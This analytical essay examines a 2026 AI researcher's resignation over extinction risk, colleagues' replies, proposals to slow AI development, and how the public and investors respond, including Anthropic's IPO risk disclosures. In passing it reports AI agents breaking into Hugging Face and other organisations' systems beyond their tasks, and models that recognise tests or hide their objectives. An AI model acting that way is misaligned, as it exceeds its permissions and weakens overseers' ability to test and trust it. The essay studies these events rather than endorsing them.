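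Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they have to get there first. This is Anthropic's founding argument, and Coxon gave it as a reason to leave. In his last posts, about who should decide, he wrote that the final stage of the race "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (an office chat program). According to *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post about the thread (paddo, 2026), he thought that fixing the problem "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

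Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure the researchers work under, though Coxon did not say it was fake. He also said he was leaving the industry altogether.

The next day he narrowed his accusation in an interview with Axios. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, but he worried about what would happen later. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at the company justify pressing on.

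That interview is hard to reconcile with his claim that neither company is acting responsibly, unless he thinks building such systems in a race is irresponsible however careful the builders are. That is a judgment about Anthropic's strategy, and he offered no evidence of misconduct. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he complained that his team could not get computing power, which other staff could confirm or deny. Coxon's only claim that other staff could check in the same way was about what his colleagues believed.

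Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had failed to answer the most important question, what people should do about the danger. That is a little unfair, since Coxon had suggested a temporary ban. But only governments could impose one, and he suggested nothing that most of his readers could do themselves.

### Four months and an unvested grant

Accounts of how long Coxon worked at Anthropic vary. He told Mills it was four months. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reprints a reply in which Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, wrote that he was surprised by such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". paddo cites a report that Coxon joined in July, which would make it about two months at most. Coxon's figure fits best with what else he told Mills: Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any equity vests, and he left two months before his would have.

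Even four months is little time to judge a company. Most of Coxon's three years were at OpenAI, so his description of its culture deserves more weight than his description of Anthropic's.

Coxon gave up all his Anthropic equity, but he would have had to keep working to earn most of it. If, for example, his grant vested evenly over four years, with the first eighth due after six months, then by leaving at four months he lost an eighth that he could have had by keeping quiet until November. A person who wanted attention and did not believe the warning would probably have waited. Daniel Kokotajlo made a larger sacrifice in 2024, because he risked equity he had already earned.

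"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told Mills. That is true, but he kept his equity in OpenAI, a competitor. He probably wasn't trying to damage Anthropic for OpenAI's benefit, because he attacked OpenAI in the same posts and accused its staff of taking the danger less seriously.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a less flattering account in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He wrote that Coxon had belonged to an organised movement of people worried about AI before he joined either lab, and had chosen his timing with its help. Goertzel still thought Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt and his technical ability was real. If Goertzel is right about the history, outsiders can learn less about the labs from the resignation, because Coxon did not need to see anything alarming inside them to become afraid. The history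 would not affect Coxon's report of what other people there believe, and those people could speak for themselves.

### The replies from inside

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after the first post. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that work on the problem was not clearly on track to solve it. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected his post and several others.

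Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote his own thread, saying he was not speaking for the company. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that senior staff worry about this more than junior staff do. In his view, commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors stop the companies from giving up the work. He added that researchers have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", but that nobody can yet align these systems dependably (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

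Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, replied in a personal capacity that Coxon's view was common among her peers and that there was not yet a viable scientific plan for dealing with AI that improves itself. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, replied that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet, and that stopping this had been "literally my day job". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied that he did not know how likely literal extinction was, but thought that at the current "frankly terrifying pace" humanity would be quite lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes.

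Drake Thomas of Anthropic responded to the marketing explanation by promising that he and his colleagues were "just fucking scared". He said he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of getting out alive. Nobody can offer him that exchange, so he gave up nothing by saying this. Zeteo asked whether the staff would really give up their money once Anthropic went public.

Hubinger's post was riskier for the company. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the post could complicate the company's coming share offering. A company using fear as advertising would be unlikely to have its head of alignment science announce, just before it sold shares to the public, that it had no plan for its most important problem.

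Together, the replies are strong evidence for what Coxon said about people's beliefs. Hubinger and Marks know many of the senior staff at Anthropic, and neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate. But people who agreed with Coxon had more reason to reply than people who disagreed and did not want an argument in front of millions. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought a substantial group of lab employees shared Coxon's views but was not sure they were a majority. A lab could find out with an anonymous staff survey that defined "catastrophe" and broke the answers down by seniority, which would also test Marks's claim about senior employees.

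The replies also can't show that the fear is justified. Lambert described people at the labs, especially Anthropic, as working with "a religious energy" and thought the environment distorted their judgment. Colleagues who talk to one another every day will often reach the same estimate, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached it separately.

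Anthropic and OpenAI said little. Neither immediately answered the Associated Press, whose report ABC7 published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic later gave CBS a statement mentioning "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time "calls for extreme caution".

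### What "more than 10%" means

If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction would be about 1% a year. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of everyone dying is equivalent to about 80 million expected deaths a year. About 60 million people now die each year from all causes.

Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" but was worried that AI might soon develop and improve itself to the point where it threatened humanity, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). He can therefore accept Anthropic's "low" ratings for its current models and still fear a catastrophe within the decade.

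Hubinger's estimate combines at least two guesses: how likely AI powerful enough to kill everyone is to arrive within ten years, and how likely it is to kill everyone if it does arrive. He did not publish these guesses separately, and very different combinations could produce the same estimate. He also did not explain how he thought AI would cause extinction.

| Chance that such AI arrives within ten years | Chance that it then kills everyone | Total |
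|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% |

The difference matters when new evidence arrives. If it became certain that such AI was coming this decade, someone with the beliefs in the top row would raise their total from 10% to 12.5%, and someone with the beliefs in the bottom row would raise theirs to 50%.

Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about people losing control of advanced AI. She called the second figure close to Hubinger's. AI Impacts got the same two medians in a larger survey of 2,778 respondents in late 2023.

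The similarity is misleading, because those questions set no deadline and covered permanent loss of power as well as death. The 2023 survey also asked about the next 100 years, and the median was again 5%. Spread evenly, that is about 0.05% a year, a twentieth of Hubinger's rate, so he is far more worried than the typical researcher was in 2023. Some of the difference may be due to advances in AI since then, and some to the kind of person who chooses to work on alignment. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, told the BBC on 9 September that 10% was a reasonable estimate.

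Some critics objected to giving any number. The software engineer Jake Gold wrote in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate. But nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro, in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026), accepted that people can analyse events that have never happened, but he wanted forecasters to state their assumptions and say which observations would change their minds. He also pointed out that Coxon wrote "could", which people easily drop when they repeat his warning as a date.

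Davila Montenegro's standard is good, and Hubinger's post does not meet it. But the case for acting does not depend on the exact number. If Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high, there is still a 1% chance of extinction within a decade, and few people would accept that from any other industry.

Lambert disagrees by much more than a factor of ten. He thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes cyber attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons seriously. His view rests on doubts about recursive self-improvement. He expects AI's help with research to bring useful but limited gains, which he calls "lossy self-improvement", because today's models are superhuman at some mathematics and programming but weak at intuition and creativity, and people still have to decide how a lab uses its resources. He also read the break-in at Hugging Face as a case of agents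 trying too hard to do what people had told them.

One of Lambert's readers replied that the break-in showed how people can lose control of AI even if it doesn't improve itself. METR and Redwood had found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task, and that they occasionally hesitated on ethical grounds but rarely stopped. The reader is right about control, but Lambert's main point still holds. An attack that hurt nobody is poor evidence about whether a much more capable system would kill everyone, unless models improve quickly and keep the same faults.

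### Why this one reached everybody

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the audiences for several resignations. Leike's posts in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on Anthropic's safeguards team, resigned in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril" and got about 1 million. By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million, about 28 times as many as Leike and 170 times as many as Sharma. (These are views, not people, since one person can see a post several times.)

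Sharma is the most useful comparison because he left the same company seven months earlier with a similar message, and his job was more relevant than Coxon's. So neither the speaker's expertise nor the content of the warning can explain the difference.

paddo thinks the replies explain it. When earlier researchers resigned, their former colleagues mostly said nothing, but this time senior people confirmed the story within hours. Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people reveal a belief they had kept to themselves once they see that others share it. The timing fits, because Hubinger replied before most of the 169 million views, and his own post had 40 million by 10 September. But people at the labs had already revealed much of the belief. The heads of three labs had signed a sentence about extinction in 2023, and Amodei had published 38 pages on the subject in January.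 Hubinger's reply was shorter and blunter than either, and it included a number that fits in a headline.

When Sharma resigned, readers had to imagine an AI system that ignores its limits, but by September the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had also given them real examples. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that only days before Coxon's posts, OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had said that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. Lichtenberg adds that public opinion had turned against data centres since the spring, so many people who knew little about alignment were already angry with AI companies.

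Coxon also had help publicizing his posts. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting him, he made his first post 18 minutes later, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes of that. Kokotajlo appeared the same day on Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world. Goertzel saw this as a well-orchestrated campaign. Lambert called it "opportunistic media coordination". He suspected that Coxon had asked safety groups to spread the posts, which Lambert considered normal, and thought nobody involved had expected such a large response.

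The launch probably helped in the first hour, but it can't explain the size of the audience, because companies and campaigners arrange exclusive stories every week and almost none reaches 100 million views. The launch also doesn't make Coxon insincere, because someone who believes that everyone may die has good reason to plan the announcement carefully.

Luck may partly explain Coxon's huge audience. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more people repeat it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience therefore does not make his warning more credible than Sharma's, but his colleagues' replies do, at least about what lab staff believe.

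### Amodei's answer

According to paddo, Amodei told CNN on 13 September, the day after he published his essay on slowing down, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for alarm. The first, he writes, is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This was starting to happen at Anthropic too. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of agents that was more capable but no worse behaved could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

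He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
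3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

In January Amodei called a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", but in September he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from such weak ones. He compared that research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are a "gold mine of insight", and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

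| | Coxon | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Self-improving AI that could kill everyone | Self-improving AI that people can't understand or control, and swarms of misaligned agents |
| Remedy | Costly measures, possibly including a temporary ban on making models more capable | Slower progress, but no halt to training or technical progress |
| Who decides | Not a private company | Anthropic alone for the first step, then companies with democratic governments, then countries together |
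| Anthropic's place in the race | A reason to leave | A way to raise standards across the industry |

paddo concludes that agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing" for Amodei. That goes too far, since outside evaluators can embarrass a company, and Anthropic had begun working with some by November. Amodei also assigned two of his three steps partly or wholly to governments. But paddo is right about the central disagreement. Coxon thinks that a company shouldn't decide whether to continue, and under Amodei's plan Anthropic continues unless somebody else stops it.

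*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raised the commercial objection, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leader loses little if everybody slows down together, because the order stays the same. Amodei himself claims, as one benefit of coordinated pacing, that developers would not have to sacrifice commercial advantage. The plan could still be good for the public, but Amodei's support for the second step is weak evidence of concern. The first step is stronger evidence, because Anthropic took it before its rivals had to.

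An OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field raised a more basic objection in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, writing that pacing alone will not adequately limit the long-term risk. According to the statement, models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. Future experiments will then reveal almost nothing new about how models would act without human control, and models will "increasingly seem aligned even when they are not".

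If the OpenAI researcher is right, an extra year or two is worth much less than Amodei thinks. Amodei's case depends on experiments with current models, and researchers learn little from them if the models behave differently when they know they are being tested. Coxon told Mills that models which recognise tests are "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Researchers can still study a model's internal workings, so the extra time would have some use. But a lab that slows down should be able to say which questions it expects to answer in that time, and how it would know if the answers were wrong.

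In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but in that passage he did not say what evidence would persuade it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

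### Whether to stay

Coxon told Time that he thought his colleagues stayed because of an atmosphere "of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible (Booth, 2026, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, quoted that passage a month later in an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Bengio (2026) asked those who truly prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. He began by saying that for years he had dismissed colleagues' warnings because he wanted to continue the work he loved. He thought the people he was addressing might be making the same mistake.

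Coxon mainly argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with a company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that it alone would use such AI morally. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time. So he sees little reason to wait inside a lab for the situation to improve.

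Bengio has a stake in the answer. He runs LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he writes in his letter that it needs people. He states this openly, and a researcher who leaves a lab does need somewhere else to work. His standard that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" is less convincing, because taken literally it would forbid almost any research on powerful AI, probably including his own.

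Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all that lab staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. Amodei's November essay, which was not a reply to Bengio, gives another reason. He describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company attracts the best people and its rivals copy its practices to compete for them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. On that view, safety staff have power because companies compete to hire them, but only if they are sometimes willing to leave.

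Coxon's warning seems to have become credible because Hubinger, Marks and Benton still worked at Anthropic and could say it was accurate. If everyone who agreed with him had already left, Anthropic could have presented him as a newcomer who misunderstood the company.

Past departures also give little reason to think that leaving slows a lab down. OpenAI lost nearly half its AGI safety researchers in 2024, by Kokotajlo's count, and later released more capable models. But the safety staff who stayed did not prevent the July 2026 break-in either.

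The effect of a resignation depends largely on whether the lab can replace the person who leaves. Suppose a safety researcher's work provides 10 units of risk reduction, and her employer could replace her with someone 80% as good. Her staying then adds only 2 units, so she should leave for any outside job where she would add more. If a hundred such researchers left together, the lab could not replace them all, and the world would lose nearly all of their 1,000 units. The lab might then have to slow down, as Bengio hopes, or continue with worse safeguards. His advice is therefore easier to defend for one researcher than for all of them.

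Resigning is even easier to defend for pretraining researchers like Coxon, because their departure slows the lab slightly, while a safety researcher's departure makes it slightly less cautious. Someone who makes models more capable and believes they may kill everyone can't justify staying by saying the work makes the models safer. The best remaining argument for staying is that a rival would build the same thing anyway, and Coxon had heard that argument at Anthropic before he resigned.

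## How the public and investors respond to the labs' warnings

When Anthropic staff backed Jacob Coxon in September 2026, they were answering people who think the labs talk about extinction to advertise their products. Their sincerity only partly answers that charge, because a sincere warning can still sell a product. Whether it does depends on how the audience responds. Coxon's first post got well over 100 million views, but the view count doesn't show what those readers came to believe, buy or vote for.

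### Why a warning might sell the product

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into fears. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects Vinsel's 2021 post with the writer Cory Doctorow's example of Meta's "mind-control ray", the exaggerated claim that the company's technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. Anyone who warns the public about this supposed power also tells investors that Meta's advertising works. Vice later discussed Vinsel's idea on a podcast about fears of AI.

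When labs warn about their own products, they are also claiming that those products are powerful, according to The State of AI, a website about the industry, which writes that "Danger is a power claim." An essay in Undark, a science magazine, says that businesses and schools hear that AI is powerful enough to end the world and fear being left behind without it. Politicians, it says, hear the same warning and decide that China must not build such AI first, which is an argument for more investment and lighter regulation.

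Labs could benefit from these warnings even if everyone giving them is sincere. If one lab's founders are terrified of AI and say so, and another's aren't, the first lab will grow faster if talking about the danger attracts attention, recruits and money. After some years, most of the industry's leaders will be people who sincerely fear a catastrophe. Anthropic's early history fits this account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that its founders promised to be more careful than their rivals and received early investment from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Both are major donors to the AI safety movement. But they were already worried about AI, so their investments aren't evidence that a warning would win over an ordinary investor.

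If warnings pay in this way, four things should be true:

1. People who hear a warning think AI is more powerful than they did before.
2. They trust the company that gave it at least as much as before.
3. Customers buy more of the product.
4. Investors value the company more highly than a similar company that kept quiet.

The predictions about sales and valuation matter most. The first prediction can't settle the argument, because a sincere warning with no commercial value would also make people think AI was powerful.

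### What extinction headlines do to readers

The best evidence on the first prediction comes from a study of a different question, which was whether the 2023 extinction statement's critics were right that such warnings would distract people from harm AI was already doing. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

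Participants in three groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about extinction, another's about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about AI's benefits. A fourth group read nothing. The researchers then asked how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, reused measures from the first two.

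| What people rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |

(* Not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.)

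If reading about extinction distracted people from present harms, the last three rows would show minus signs. There is only one, for an effect that narrowly missed statistical significance and disappeared in the larger experiment. Even people who had just read about extinction rated present harms as more likely than extinction.

The headlines made AI seem slightly more dangerous, with an increase of 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the scale's length. This supports the first prediction for AI's power to do harm, but businesses pay for its power to do useful work. Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI's "perceived power" in their second experiment, but they don't report the result in the paper's main text. The experiments used news headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in one style, so they don't show how people react to a statement from a company that sells AI.

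A lecture audience at Harvard University moved in the same direction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people were choosing between ranges 20 points wide, so it moved up only one range. Even before the event, this audience was far more worried than most people.

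Critics also say that warnings about existential risk distract governments, a claim that an experiment on readers can't test. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of an open letter about existential risk. The letter evidently influenced what she said, but that doesn't show that it led her or her officials to neglect other problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how such warnings affect funding and regulators' attention.

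*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for why warnings and investment rose together. ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the faster development that followed made other people afraid of it. If that is right, the rise in investment led to the warnings, rather than resulting from them as the critics claim.

### Trust in the people who warn

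People may judge the same words differently when they come from a chief executive, a safety researcher, someone who has just resigned, or a professor with no shares in a lab. Researchers could test this by showing several groups the same text and changing only the speaker it is attributed to.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI experts read a passage by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Russell's passage summarised the alignment problem, Joy's dealt mainly with other technologies, and Aschenbrenner's was a vivid story about the near future. Any difference between the groups could therefore be due to the argument or the style rather than the author's name. *Paper Summary*, on research with American and Dutch audiences, reports that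 people generally trust mainstream media more than YouTube channels. This suggests that the source probably matters, but the finding doesn't cover companies warning about their own products.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 and found that they trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. The main reason was that they thought AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences.

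Leaders of the big labs warned of dangerous consequences throughout those years. Many Americans seem to have agreed that AI was dangerous without giving AI scientists credit for saying so, which counts against the second prediction. But this evidence is indirect, because the surveys asked about AI scientists in general, not about Anthropic or OpenAI, and people who thought AI was dangerous may have had scams and fake videos in mind.

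Those surveys also ended before September 2026. To measure the effect of Coxon's resignation, a pollster would need to ask similar samples the same questions before and after it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey that could serve as a baseline, though an early one. The survey measured trust in AI companies and support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems among a nationally representative sample of 1,099 people in the United States. If the same survey found a large change today, three years of experience with chatbots or the summer's break-ins could explain it as well as anything Coxon wrote.

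### Customers and voters

Some people in the industry think that talk of doom is bad for business. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Both men had an interest in blaming critics instead of the product, but neither acted as if he believed that fear helps sell AI.

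In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said that some executives see the warnings as genuine concern. He thought such honesty could partly make up for weak regulation without slowing the companies' growth. But according to the article, the warnings could backfire if frightened voters demand more regulation.

*Paper Summary* reports that people who had become more aware of AI's dangers widely supported government regulation. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, and recorded their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an argument for safety rules that worked with all four groups. The argument began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and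 harm to children, then turned to the break-in at Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe.

Focus groups are too small to represent the country, and this firm was looking for ways to build support for regulation, so it would not have noticed if a message helped sell software. Still, frightening the public into wanting regulation is a bad result for a company that only wanted publicity. It is less of a problem for a company that wants the regulation anyway, which is why critics often combine the claim that the warnings are marketing with the charge of regulatory capture.

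Sales figures don't settle the third prediction. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue from July to September at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which he considered slow for the company. But Coxon and his colleagues posted their warnings only in the last few weeks of that period, and Mowshowitz gave other explanations for the slow growth, including models that people disliked and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. A lab could test the prediction much better by showing a passage about catastrophic risk to half the visitors to its sales page and comparing how much the two halves bought.

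### Extinction as a risk factor

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 made investors' reactions easier to observe. Before an American company sells shares to the public, it must file a prospectus that describes its business and its risks. Two days after Coxon's posts, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would deal with "we might cause the end of civilization", which it called "a doozy of a risk factor".

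Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic also warned that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are, because they are getting better at hiding their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also disclosed that four of its models had accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation during tests.

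A company has strong legal reasons to disclose such risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a prospectus contains a false statement about something important, or misleads them by leaving something important out. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

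Investors bought about $81 billion of shares in the main offering, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). If a court found that an undisclosed risk had reduced the value of those shares by a tenth, claims could reach about $8 billion. Including a paragraph about extinction costs almost nothing by comparison and gives the company a defence if the danger materialises. Some courts have also ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened, so Anthropic had good reason to mention the break-ins.

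The State of AI argued in September that existential risk had been easy for Anthropic to discuss because it set the company apart from competitors, and that a document signed by its officers and directors would be different. That is partly true, since a false statement in such a document can be very expensive. But the law punishes a company much more readily for leaving out a danger than for listing an unnecessary one, so a warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that the people who signed it are afraid.

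The length of the risk section is weak evidence too. Mills counts 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the next longest, from the quantum computing company Quantinuum, has 50,400, so a company can write a long one without selling frontier AI. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and he calls for a second prospectus for the public. His complaint is about the law, because a prospectus is legally required in order to protect people who buy shares.

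If Anthropic believed that danger sells shares, its filing was an obvious place to emphasise it. But Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought the company was playing down the danger to sound as normal as possible. He found only brief mentions of existential risk, and thought that Anthropic mostly treated alignment as a routine problem. According to Nolan, Amodei estimates a 10 to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, but the filing's words "could pose" would be just as accurate if the chance were 0.1%.

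Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). This is some evidence that a reputation for caution doesn't reliably bring in customers, although lawyers tend to be pessimistic in risk sections.

Critics can find better support in Anthropic's business plan. According to Mowshowitz, the plan centers on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. In September, Amodei had cited the same process as a reason for alarm. Whatever he intended, such a forecast can attract shareholders as well as frighten the public.

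### What the share price can show

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they began trading on 19 November. They opened 34% higher (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and ended the first day 17% above the IPO price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They later closed at $106.45, at the time their highest price since the listing (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*), and also reached a record intraday high (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*).

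| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | just over $97 | +17% |
| The following week, lowest point | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 3 December, close | $119.68 | +44% |

The shares rose 62% from their lowest point to the close on 3 December. The warnings in the prospectus stayed the same over that period, but other things changed. US share indexes were at seven-month lows on the first day of trading, and technology shares had fallen in the weeks before the rebound. By December Anthropic was about to join the Nasdaq 100 index, which could push the price up further, according to *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), because funds that track the index would have to buy the shares. Investors were also weighing news about AI and cryptography.

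Any effect the warnings had was probably in the price before trading began. The Straits Times had reported the phrase about existential risks on 29 September, seven weeks earlier, and Anthropic's leaders had been saying similar things for years. Finding out whether $83 was higher or lower because of the warnings would require an otherwise identical company that hadn't given them. OpenAI would be a poor comparison even if its shares were trading, because it gives similar warnings.

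It is also unclear whether a warning should raise or lower a lab's price. Suppose investors think a lab will be worth $400 billion if AI transforms the economy and $25 billion if it doesn't. If they see a 20% chance of transformation, they would value the lab at $100 billion. A warning that raises that chance to 30% would increase the value to $137.5 billion. But the warning may also persuade them that governments might restrict such powerful AI, which would reduce the $400 billion to $100 billion. If they put the chance of restriction above about 42%, they would value the lab at less than they did before the warning.

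The risk of extinction should have little effect on a lab's share price. An investor who expects a 10% chance that everyone dies gains nothing by moving money from Anthropic into a supermarket chain, since both investments would be worthless if that happened. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes how investors struggle to judge the technology's promise and its dangers. A high share price doesn't mean that they have considered the danger of extinction and dismissed it.

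Anthropic shareholders who think the company's warnings cost them money can sell their shares, but they don't have the votes to stop the warnings. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board.

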